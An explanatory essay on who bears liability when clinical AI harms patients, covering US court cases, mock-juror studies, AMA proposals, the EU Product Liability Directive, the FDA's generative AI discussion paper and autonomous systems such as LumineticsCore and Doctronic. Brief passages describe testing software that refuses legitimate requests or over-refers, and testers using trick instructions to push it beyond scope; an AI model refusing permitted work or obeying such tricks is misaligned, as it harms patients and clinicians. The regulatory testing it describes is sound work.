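The man could argue that the assistant's design was defective because it didn't show the search period, or that the developer failed to warn users about it. Under strict product liability, he wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused his injury. But US courts have not settled whether software is a product. Most decisions up to 2023 suggested that it is not, according to Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023*. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed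 a design-defect claim against the chatbot company Character Technologies, reasoning that a chatbot can be a product.

The developer would probably reply that the hospital chose the two-year limit. Cerner, which makes health-record software, used a similar defence in *Lowe v. Cerner*. A doctor had ordered continuous monitoring of a surgical patient's blood oxygen, but the software set the start time later than she intended. His oxygen level fell unnoticed and he suffered brain damage. The trial court ruled for Cerner in 2020. Yeary (2020) notes that the hospital had configured the system itself and used it for six years before the injury.

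The Fourth Circuit reversed that ruling in November 2022 by two votes to one. The majority held that a jury could reasonably find two design defects (Becker's Hospital Review, *Oracle Cerner ordered to stand trial in brain damage lawsuit*) and found enough evidence for a failure-to-warn claim (Boranian, 2022). The opinion, *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), is unpublished and so not binding precedent, but it suggests that a developer can't count on escaping a claim just because the customer chose the settings.

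Under the *learned intermediary* doctrine, a drug or device maker that adequately warns the prescribing clinician doesn't also have to warn the patient. Etkin and Joralemon think this may still protect the developer of an AI tool that advises clinicians, but they cite scholars who doubt that a clinician can act as an intermediary for a system whose reasoning she can't see. The doctrine would help this developer only if its warning to the clinician was adequate, and a general instruction to verify answers may not be enough when the developer knew that hospitals could limit the search.

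**FDA review.** In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks most state-law claims about a device's safety. Most AI devices go through clearance instead, which generally doesn't block such claims, though a developer can cite clearance as evidence of care. A developer that treats its product as non-device CDS has no FDA review to cite. The lack of review doesn't prove the product was defective, but the man's lawyer could argue that the developer wrongly avoided it. Several drugs can prevent migraines, so an assistant that names only one arguably fails the FDA's third criterion and falls outside the agency's policy on single recommendations.

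The instruction to check each answer helps the developer argue that the product is not a medical device and, in court, that the doctor was responsible for the final decision.

If the hospital itself had built the assistant on an open-weight model, the patient could still sue the company that released the model. But that company would have a strong argument that it never designed a prescribing tool.

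### What the contract changes

Suppose a jury awards $1 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the doctor, 20% to the hospital and 30% to the developer. Under *proportionate liability*, they owe $500,000, $200,000 and $300,000. If the doctor is the hospital's employee, the hospital is also responsible for the doctor's share, for a total of $700,000.

The contract can increase that amount. Many software contracts contain an *indemnification clause*, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims. If the hospital has promised to cover claims that arise from clinical use, it may also have to reimburse the developer for its $300,000. The hospital would then bear the full $1 million, although the jury attributed 30% of the fault to the developer.

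Some states instead apply *joint and several liability*, which lets the patient collect the full amount from any defendant at fault. This protects him if the developer has no money. The hospital would pay the $1 million and then try to recover $300,000 from the developer. If the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, the hospital gets back at most $120,000.

The patient didn't sign the contract, so these clauses generally don't limit what he can claim, but his own conduct can. If he left asthma off his registration form and the jury finds him 10% at fault, he would receive $900,000 in a state that reduces damages by the patient's share of fault. In the few states that keep the older rule of contributory negligence, he would receive nothing.

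A hospital should therefore read these clauses alongside the tool's settings. It might accept responsibility for its own choices, but it has little reason to indemnify the developer for defects in a product it can't inspect.

### Very few court cases

| Case | Software | Clinician involved | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lowe v. Cerner* | Order entry, no AI | Yes | Appeals court allowed a trial, 2022 |
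| *Sampson v. HeartWise* | Heart screening with set protocols | Yes | Developer not held liable, 2023 |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Consumer chatbot | No | Product claim allowed, 2025; settled January 2026 |
| *Winters v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT | No | Pending |

None of these cases concerns a clinician who followed or overruled a modern AI model. The closest is the Supreme Court of Alabama's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), a wrongful-death suit. HeartWise's software labelled each heart test normal or abnormal, and the report went to both the physician and the patient. According to the opinion on FindLaw, a witness testified that no independent doctor reviewed the data before the report went back to the clinic, and that HeartWise left clinical judgement to the clinic. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer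 avoided liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. That term seems to have protected the developer even against someone who hadn't signed the agreement.

In *Winters*, a Florida pastor alleges that he relied on ChatGPT's medical guidance and delayed seeking care. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, according to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* reports that the court has grouped the case with other ChatGPT suits in San Francisco. A ruling could clarify whether a chatbot is a product, but the case involves no doctor between the software and the patient.

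One reason for the shortage is that most malpractice claims settle privately, and the rest can take years. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to act as jurors.

### How mock jurors assign blame

The first experiment of this kind was Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), which used a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated it with 1,202 US adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while US juries choose between experts hired by each side.

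Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI system about her chemotherapy dose. The researchers varied whether the AI recommended the standard dose and whether the doctor agreed. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

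| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Different dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Same dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Different dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Among US adults, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave. The effect is modest, and every average is above the scale's midpoint of 4. Participants judged only one scenario, in which a non-standard dose was a plausible choice. Prescribing propranolol to someone with asthma is a clearer mistake, so the doctor in the migraine case shouldn't expect the same leniency.

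Radiology experiments show larger effects. Bernstein and colleagues recruited 1,334 US adults, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that about 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI, and 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) reports that 72.9% sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed. In a second case, where the radiologist missed a lung cancer that the AI had detected, the share was 78.7%.

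When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, half of the study participants sided with the patient. That share fell to a third when participants were told how often the AI's negative results were wrong. A hospital's own tests of the AI could therefore matter in court, because the results would show a jury how often a careful doctor should disagree with it.

The same group tested whether the order of work matters. In one version of the brain-bleed case, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's warning. In the other, he read it before the warning and again after it. He reached the same wrong conclusion in both. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient after the single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after the double reading. The experiment can't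 separate the benefit of reading twice from the benefit of reading once without AI. Still, it gives hospitals a legal reason, as well as the safety reasons, to have clinicians commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

These participants judged short written cases, without the rival experts and group deliberation of a real trial, so the results are better evidence of the direction of an effect than of a hospital's chance of losing a lawsuit. They may still influence doctors. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the consequences of wrongly disagreeing with AI give radiologists an incentive not to disagree. Some may order extra scans to protect themselves. A doctor who accepts a warning because she fears a lawsuit isn't exercising the judgement that is supposed to make the output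 advisory.

Nguyen and colleagues studied how people reassign blame when they can't place it on the AI. They asked 199 US adults to divide fault among the victim, the user, the company deploying the AI and the AI system, and 36% gave the AI a share. The researchers then explained that the AI couldn't legally bear fault and asked participants to divide it again. Some of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation. None of the four scenarios took place in a clinic, though one concerned a weight-loss plan. If jurors in malpractice trials behave similarly, they may shift blame from the AI to the doctor who used it.

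### Where responsibility should lie

RAPS reports that the FDA's August discussion paper on generative AI devices drew more than 500 comments. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups argued makers should be accountable for their tools' safety and performance because they are best equipped to evaluate them. But state courts and legislatures, rather than the FDA, largely decide who compensates an injured patient.

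The AMA has taken the argument to lawmakers. On 29 October it published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and criticises vendors' indemnification clauses, as Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports. Its principle is that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm. In November it called for laws that would:

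- protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended
- require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance
- make companies disclose their products' limitations and performance.

Under AMA policy, a hospital, insurer or vendor that requires the use of a particular product should answer for any harmful errors that result.

These proposals respond to the objection that saying "a clinician decides" can shift liability to someone who has no realistic means of checking the system. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for the way the nearest human operator absorbs blame for a machine's failure, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. Johns Hopkins researchers argue that in medicine, too, responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people assume the operator controls the technology. They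 note that people consistently see physicians as more liable than vendors or health systems.

In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue that even when software lets an organisation hand a task to an outside system, responsibility stays with the organisation if checking the output is costly or if contracts and professional rules make responsibility difficult to transfer. Clinical decision support is one of their examples. Their theory helps explain why hospitals and doctors still carry most of the risk, but it doesn't show that they should.

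The best answer to the objection is that only the clinician knows the patient. The developer never met the man with migraines, and the doctor could have found out about his asthma by asking one question. If the law fully protected her, she would have less reason to ask. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) notes that liability is likely to influence whether physicians follow AI advice, how hospitals implement AI tools, and how developers build them.

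Each argument is right about a different kind of error. In the migraine case, all three defendants could easily have prevented the injury. The doctor could have asked about asthma, the hospital could have extended the search, and the developer could have displayed the search period. Dividing the damages among them seems fair. But suppose the assistant had miscalculated a dose, and the doctor could have found the error only by repeating the whole calculation. She could not practically have done that in the time she had, so most of the responsibility should fall on the developer, or on the hospital if it set the time limit.

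The AMA's proposed protection depends heavily on the words "as intended". The maker of an advisory tool intends the doctor to check its output. A doctor who accepted the propranolol suggestion unchecked didn't use the assistant as intended, so on a strict reading the law wouldn't protect her. On a looser reading, it would protect her even though she failed to ask an obvious question. A better law would specify what checks the doctor must make and require the hospital to give her the time and information to make them.

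AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, urged the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that a device's risk rating should reflect the whole path from output to clinical action, including whether a human reviews the output and how qualified that person is.

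A regulator can reasonably give a maker credit for having a clinician review its product's output if the clinician catches errors. But the Kenyan and mammogram studies described earlier found that clinicians often don't, so the regulator should ask for evidence of how many errors reviewers catch with that product. Otherwise the maker could have to prove less because a doctor is present, and the doctor could then be liable for whatever the maker didn't test.

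### The EU's new product liability rules

From 9 December 2026, EU law will make it easier for patients to claim compensation from developers. Member states must write the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), into national law by that date. It replaces rules from 1985 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Cleary Gottlieb's *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (2026) explains that the directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after the deadline. The old rules will therefore still apply to many tools already in hospitals.

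Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product regardless of fault, according to Inside Privacy. If the man with asthma lived in the EU and the assistant was new enough to be covered, he would have to show that it was defective and caused his injury, but not that the developer was careless. The directive eases his burden of proof if the case is so technically complex that the burden would be excessively difficult to meet, EUbusiness reports. It also introduces duties to disclose evidence, according to Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

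The doctor's mistake wouldn't reduce what the developer owes the patient. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability isn't reduced when someone else's act or omission also contributed to the damage, although national law may let the manufacturer recover part of the money from that person. Reed Smith adds that companies can't exclude or limit this liability by contract.

The directive leaves malpractice law in place, so the man could still sue the doctor or the hospital for negligence under national law. The definition of a manufacturer also includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A hospital that builds its own assistant could therefore be liable for a defect even if it tested the assistant carefully and its doctors did nothing wrong.

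## When software is allowed to act

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant drafts repeat prescriptions for blood pressure tablets, and a doctor signs each one. The hospital then changes a permission setting so that a renewal goes straight to the pharmacy if the patient's latest blood pressure and kidney tests fall within set limits. The software produces the same drafts as before, but its output is now autonomous.

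This is more honest than a signature on an unread draft, since nobody claims that a doctor checked the prescription. But it removes any chance of her catching a mistake, so the hospital needs stronger evidence about the software. The federal exclusion for decision support wouldn't cover software that issues a prescription, because it does more than recommend one. State law also applies, because it determines who may prescribe.

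### The FDA's grid

The FDA's fullest account of how it might regulate such tools is the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the discussion paper it released on 18 August 2026. It sketches a grid for rating the risk of each software function. One axis is what the function does, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four positions on it:

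- non-directive information, such as a risk score for a future cardiovascular event
- action-directing information, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care
- action under a health professional's supervision
- fully autonomous action.

The other axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe. Innolitics reports where the FDA's examples fall.

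| Example | What the function does | Consequences of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for a poison ivy rash | Directs action | Low on the axis |
| Advising whether chest pain needs emergency care | Directs action | High |
| Advising how to adjust long-acting insulin | Directs action | High |
| Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Takes action | Lower than for the stroke drug |
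| Starting orders for a clot-dissolving drug in a stroke | Takes action | High |

Bad advice about chest pain may lead a person to stay at home and die of a heart attack, even though the advice is only information. A clot-dissolving drug can save a patient whose stroke is caused by a clot, but it can be fatal if the stroke is a bleed.

The risk in the antibiotic example is hard to judge because an unnecessary course does most people little harm, but penicillin can kill someone who is allergic to it. The risk depends partly on whether the software can find an allergy recorded in an old note. The assistant in the migraine case missed asthma recorded in this way.

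Some features would move a function up the grid. The FDA is considering a higher rating for software that produces a measurement or laboratory result, even if it doesn't direct anyone to act, because users often can't check such results themselves. The same output may also carry more risk when the user is a patient rather than a professional, or a generalist rather than a specialist, according to the law firm WSGR.

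Missed emergencies and unnecessary hospital visits both count as errors. Suppose 1,000 people with chest pain consult a chatbot and 20 of them are having heart attacks. A chatbot that sends everyone to hospital misses none of the 20, but it also sends 980 people who didn't need to go, which lengthens the wait for the 20 who did.

### Why "talk to your doctor" changes little

A chatbot might tell a user, "This sounds like a strained muscle. Rest tonight, and talk to your doctor." The user now has a specific reason to stay home tonight and a general instruction to talk to a doctor later. Hall Render reports that, according to the FDA, such a disclaimer may not make an output that directs action any less directive. The advice to rest still stands, and at two in the morning the user may have no doctor to talk to.

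Software can also become more directive as a conversation goes on. It may begin with general facts about chest pain and, ten messages later, tell a particular person what to do. The FDA is therefore considering whether to assess risk over realistic conversations. To make a product less directive, its maker would have to change what the software tells people, for example by having it ask about breathlessness and then connect the person to a nurse.

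### An examination for software

Makers have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of its inputs. The FDA doubts that this is practical when users can type anything. Medical schools have the same problem, because no exam can cover every patient a doctor will meet. The FDA is therefore considering a competency assessment loosely based on how doctors qualify, with tests followed by evidence from practice.

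**Benchmarking** means running the finished product through large sets of test cases. The ten proposed elements fall into four groups: safety, clinical proficiency, performance across different patients and conditions, and the behavior of software that carries out multi-step tasks. In a safety test, a simulated patient might get worse from message to message while testers record how long the software takes to call for help. Other testers would try to push it beyond its permitted scope with trick instructions or emotional appeals. Refusing a legitimate request would also count as a failure.

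For software that acts, tests would check whether it recognises a fault in another system and whether it stops for human approval before an irreversible step. In the renewal example, the assistant might request the patient's allergy list and receive an empty reply because the pharmacy system is down. It should stop there, since an empty reply doesn't mean the patient has no allergies.

The maker would set the pass marks in advance. The graders would have to be independent of both the maker and the company behind the underlying model. Innolitics reports that this would apply even if the grader were a language model.

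**Clinical confirmation** would then test the product in real or realistic use. The FDA lists five approaches in order of increasing rigour:

1. running the software on information from real past patients
2. running it silently alongside live care
3. having trained actors play patients
4. having clinicians judge its output on real cases
5. conducting a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

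Not every device would need the last of these. The higher a function sits on the grid, the more evidence the FDA might expect.

Someone also has to decide how well the software must perform. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* reports that the FDA suggests comparing many devices with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". About half of clinicians are better than the median. If the median clinician makes a serious error in 4% of cases and the software matches that rate, patients whose own doctor errs in 2% of cases would do worse with the software. Patients who would otherwise see nobody for three months might do much better with it, and the FDA asks whether it should sometimes compare a device with the care people would get without it.

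An average also doesn't show how far errors spread. A doctor's blind spot harms some of her own patients, but the same blind spot in widely used software affects every clinic that has it.

Requiring software to match the median clinician would not settle who pays for a mistake. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) says it is unclear how the "average clinician" approach would fit with questions of liability.

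For a supervised function, the FDA suggests that the appropriate measure may be how well the clinician and the software perform together. The trials described earlier support this, because clinicians using AI sometimes scored lower than the AI alone.

### Less evidence before sale, more checking afterwards

The FDA is also considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for closer monitoring once it is in use. The maker would repeat the benchmark tests on a schedule, have independent clinicians review samples of real output, and watch for drift.

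Innolitics, a consultancy that helps manufacturers through FDA review, proposed this trade to an FDA committee in 2024. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a product on one group of patients, costs money before the company has earned any, and can't reveal every failure in advance. Innolitics has a commercial interest, but its point about unexpected failures is sound.

Suppose the renewal software makes a dangerous mistake once in every 2,000 prescriptions. A premarket test of 300 cases has an 86% chance of containing none. Once on sale, the software issues 1,000 renewals a day, and clinicians review a random 50 of them each day. They will see a dangerous mistake about once every 40 days, and in that time about 20 patients will have received one.

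The same 50 daily reviews would do more good in a small launch. If the software issued only 50 renewals a day and a clinician checked each before it went out, a dangerous mistake would still appear about every 40 days, but the clinician would have a chance to stop it. Far fewer patients would benefit from faster renewals, though. Monitoring can replace some premarket evidence if the launch starts small and the errors are reversible. It is a poor substitute for that evidence when the first error may be fatal, as with the stroke orders.

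In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) writes that earlier FDA guidance allowed data collected after sale to fill some gaps, but that the agency's device centre has been reluctant to accept such data in practice. She adds that the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but that in her experience this is "not always happening".

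### What the paper leaves open

The FDA describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper changes no policy, sets no expectations for future applications, and doesn't address whether the agency already has the legal authority to carry out these ideas.

The FDA paper also doesn't settle which functions are devices, a question that Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls critically important for many developers. A maker could place its product on the grid and still not know whether it needs FDA clearance. The FDA paper also doesn't explain how the grid relates to the three existing device classes, or how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

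Formal guidance may be years away. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance documents came years later. In the meantime, policy developed through decisions on individual products. For example, the FDA accepted its first predetermined change control plans in 2020, before Congress had expressly authorised them. A maker today may therefore learn more from a recent clearance than from the grid.

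### Objections to the framework

Reuter reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) that patients, health care providers and device companies responded to the paper. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but objects that makers and FDA reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a product on either. It agrees that a disclaimer doesn't make advice less directive, but wants criteria for what does, with worked examples from different areas of medicine.

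The Chamber also worries that the grid could become an unofficial classification system. If a small change in wording moved a product into a box with much heavier requirements, makers would design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk. The concern is reasonable because makers already have a strong incentive to design around the four criteria for decision support.

Its objection to rating patient-facing tools as riskier is less persuasive. The objection makes sense for a tool that prepares questions for next week's appointment, because a clinician will discuss them with the patient before treatment changes. But a patient who reads advice about her insulin can act on it within a minute, with no safeguard to stop her.

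The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it thinks the word implies a general, humanlike ability. It would rather have makers show that a product performs specific tasks safely. The difference may be small, because the FDA would choose the benchmark elements to suit each product's intended use. Lenz thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for testing that device makers already do. Her more serious criticism is that the paper doesn't discuss how a maker should write the design requirements from which its pass marks would come.

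Some legal experts also question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The FDA regulates products, but states license doctors. Members of an FDA advisory panel raised the same problem when they discussed generative AI, and some questioned whether the agency should be involved at all, according to RAPS.

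The FDA says it regulates medical devices, not generative AI as such. A product intended for diagnosis or treatment is ordinarily a device, even if a doctor used to do the same work, so the agency has a good claim to test such software before sale. That doesn't give it power to decide who may sign a prescription, so a product could pass the federal test and still be unlawful to use in a particular state.

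### An eye test that needs no eye doctor

Software that makes medical decisions alone is older than the current language models. On 11 April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. A clinic worker photographs the patient's eyes, and no clinician has to interpret the photographs. The software reports either that the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist, or that she should return for another test in 12 months.

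*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites and had full results for 819. Experts at an independent reading centre used more detailed images to establish who had the disease. The software flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease (87%) and cleared 556 of the 621 others (90%). The researchers had set minimum targets of 85% and 82.5% for these two rates in advance.

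The software therefore missed 25 people. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly and the test is repeated each year, so those misses are less dangerous than missed heart attacks. The authorisation covers only people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it requires a particular camera. Patients who have symptoms such as persistent blurred vision, or whose photographs the software can't read, need a specialist instead.

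The maker has said that it carries malpractice insurance and accepts responsibility for the software's diagnoses. AMA policy since 2019 has called for developers of autonomous systems to do this. The clinic is still responsible for choosing suitable patients and arranging the referral.

In a later randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes, Wolf and colleagues (2024) offered 81 of them the test during an ordinary diabetes appointment, and all 81 completed it. Doctors referred the other 83 to an eye clinic, and 18 of them completed an eye exam. But only 16 of the 25 with abnormal results then saw a specialist. Adoption has also been slow. Wu and colleagues (2023) found only about 15,000 US insurance claims for this kind of test by mid-2023.

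### Insulin pumps and normal chest X-rays

Software can also act alone where an error would be severe. In 2016 the FDA approved the MiniMed 670G, an insulin pump that adjusts the background dose every few minutes based on readings from a glucose sensor. The patient still enters her meals, and the pump leaves automatic mode if the sensor readings are unreliable. In the main safety study, 123 people with type 1 diabetes used it for about three months, and none had a severe episode of low blood sugar. The device went through premarket approval, so the *Riegel* decision would block most state-law claims about its safety. A patient injured by its design could find it harder to win compensation than one injured by a less thoroughly reviewed product.

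In 2022, ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received a CE mark to report normal chest X-rays in Europe without a radiologist. It reports only those it rates as normal with high confidence and passes the rest to a radiologist. Its makers accepted many unnecessary referrals to keep missed abnormalities few. Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested it on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It correctly referred 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays but identified only 120 of the 429 normal ones, so it could have correctly reported about 8% of all the X-rays without a radiologist.

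### UpDoc: a conversation around a fixed protocol

UpDoc uses AI to follow up with patients between appointments. The FDA cleared its product on 23 December 2025 (K253281). Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol, with a clinician supervising. In such a design, the language model talks to the patient, while fixed rules determine what happens next.

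By the government's count, however, the FDA had still not authorised any generative AI device as of September 2026. This may be because the count leaves out products whose clinical logic consists of fixed rules.

An earlier trial shows how that division of labour can work, although it didn't test the cleared product. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023), one of whom is now UpDoc's chief executive, gave 16 people with type 2 diabetes a voice assistant that collected their glucose readings and adjusted their insulin under a protocol their doctors had chosen. Another 16 had ordinary care. The typical patient with the assistant reached the right dose in 15 days, while most of the others still had not after eight weeks. The trial was far too small to detect rare errors.

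Clearance doesn't settle who is liable. A supervising clinician could be liable for choosing the wrong protocol or ignoring a warning, and the maker could be liable if the software recorded 80 units as 18 during a conversation.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has let software renew prescriptions, which normally requires a licensed prescriber. A state office can relax rules for companies that test AI under an agreement with it. In January 2026, Politico reported that the state was allowing Doctronic's software to renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot covered about 190 common drugs and excluded painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. The software could only renew what a clinician had already prescribed, and had to refer uncertain cases to a doctor.

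Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software could act alone. If they found no dangerous errors in 250, the rule of thumb from the section on testing would put the true rate of such errors below about 1.2%. That is reassuring for a pilot, but a rate of 1% would still mean 100 dangerous renewals in every 10,000. Doctronic had told the state that its treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, but urgent care is a different task from renewal, and agreement with a doctor doesn't show that the patient did well.

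Doctronic took out malpractice insurance to cover the software, so an injured patient would have someone to claim compensation from. Utah can waive only its own rules, so its agreement with the company doesn't determine whether the software is a device under federal law, and doesn't allow the company to prescribe in Nevada.

The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, responded with a newspaper article calling for rigorous evaluation and meaningful oversight, which Henry quotes in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*. A resolution put to the association's 2026 meeting went further, seeking model laws against using AI as a substitute for a prescribing physician or granting it an independent licence (AMA, 2026). Refusing all such software can also harm patients, because someone who can't get an appointment may stop taking their tablets.

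The FDA has begun its own pilot, TEMPO, which lets companies collect real-world data without first obtaining the usual authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent, MedTech Dive reports. Illinois doesn't let AI communicate therapeutically with clients, so these calls could be unlawful there.

### What these systems have in common

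| System | What it does alone | Main limits | Human role | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore | Detects retinopathy and advises referral or retesting | Adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy; set camera | Specialist sees flagged patients | Maker accepts responsibility for the diagnosis |
| MiniMed 670G | Adjusts background insulin | Type 1 diabetes; working sensor | Patient enters meals and can take over | Federal approval blocks most state-law claims against the maker |
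| ChestLink | Reports normal chest X-rays | High-confidence normal results only | Radiologist reads the rest | Maker for defects; hospital for its use |
| UpDoc | Talks to patients and applies a protocol | Fixed rules | Clinician supervises | Not settled by clearance |
| Doctronic in Utah | Renews prescriptions | About 190 drugs; existing prescriptions only | Doctors review early renewals and uncertain cases | Company insured for malpractice |

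Each system has a narrow task, so its errors can be counted. The eye test gives one of two answers, so a trial of 819 people could measure its performance fairly well. The same trial would reveal very little about an assistant that answers any question a doctor types. However, the published support for the Utah pilot was much weaker than for the eye test.

All five also return some cases to a person, which works only if someone is available to handle them. Suppose the hospital in the renewal example receives 1,000 renewal requests a day and its software declines 10% of them. At three minutes each, those 100 requests need five hours of a clinician's time every day. If the hospital has cut that time from the rota because the software handles renewals, the patients flagged as too risky for automatic renewal will run out of tablets.
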